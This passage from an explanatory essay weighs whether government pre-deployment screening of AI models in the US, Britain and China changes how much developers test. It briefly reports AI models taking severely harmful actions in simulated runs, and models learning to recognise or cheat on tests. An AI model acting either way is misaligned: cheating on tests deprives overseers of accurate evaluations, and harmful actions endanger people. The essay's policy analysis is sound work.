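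One government's test had displaced another's, which is different from displacing a developer's own testing but could affect it. Suppose that American officials would catch half of the flaws missed by the ordinary developer in the earlier illustration, and that British officials would then catch half of the rest. Each flaw that officials catch costs the developer $20 million. With both governments testing, the developer finds 20 per cent of flaws itself and the escape probability is 0.04. If the British stop testing, the developer tests more and finds 30 per cent, but the public is less safe because the escape probability rises to 0.07.

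Mythos 5.1 does not show whether government testing displaces a developer's own. It might have, because one tester was no longer involved, for reasons unrelated to how carefully Anthropic worked. Anthropic did test the model for the kind of behaviour that had caused trouble in July. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic had good reason to run that test after the July incident, whoever else was testing. American officials had presumably examined the model as well, and nobody has published how much testing Anthropic did on either version.

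### Other pressures on developers

The American government also influenced releases directly. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access until the government lifted them at the end of the month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had approved. These actions gave companies good reason to test their next models harder, but any extra testing would have been a response to the threat of losing sales, which CAISI's agreements do not contain.

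While government testing was growing, rivals also released models faster, models became more dangerous, companies automated more of their tests, and the summer's incidents brought bad publicity. Some models also learned to recognise tests or cheat on them, which made each hour of testing less informative. Competition reduces testing, while danger and bad publicity increase it, so a company's total could stay flat even if screening had a large effect in either direction. The dates of the American agreements help a little. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, so if screening changes testing, the first two should have changed course first. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that those two were working under updated agreements by then, and British testers had been examining models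 throughout. The American framework of August 2026 will be even harder to study because, as Londoño points out, the government publishes neither the results nor the names of the companies it invites.

### China's compulsory filing

China has required screening since 2023, when the United States and Britain were still setting up voluntary tests. Under its generative AI rules, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, notes that the system is closely tied to controlling information, while American officials are looking for threats to national security.

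The company has to do the first round of testing itself. A technical standard issued in February 2024 requires it to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that undermines the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Reviewers take a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

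After a company tests its model with questions it wrote itself, which could be easy, officials test the model with their own. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special team had come to its office to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time for reasons that were not clear, so its staff asked people at other companies what they had done, made some guesses and adjusted the model. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

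China's screening seems to reinforce companies' own testing for the dangers it covers. The law orders companies to test, and a failure keeps the service off the market, so a flaw found by officials has far worse consequences for the company than it would under the American agreements. Companies would have run some of the tests anyway, since a Chinese company whose chatbot insulted the country's leaders would be in serious trouble with or without a filing rule. The employee's story covers only one company, and it describes working out what the examiners wanted rather than looking for flaws they had missed. The government does not publish the share of models that fail, or how much testing companies did before they had to file.

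The rule seems to have had less effect on testing for the dangers that worry British and American officials. When DeepSeek, based in the same city, released its R1 model in January 2025, its technical paper reported no tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company may have run some privately, or may never have planned any. But the filing system gave it a strong reason to check R1's answers about Chinese politics and much less reason to check its answers about pathogens.
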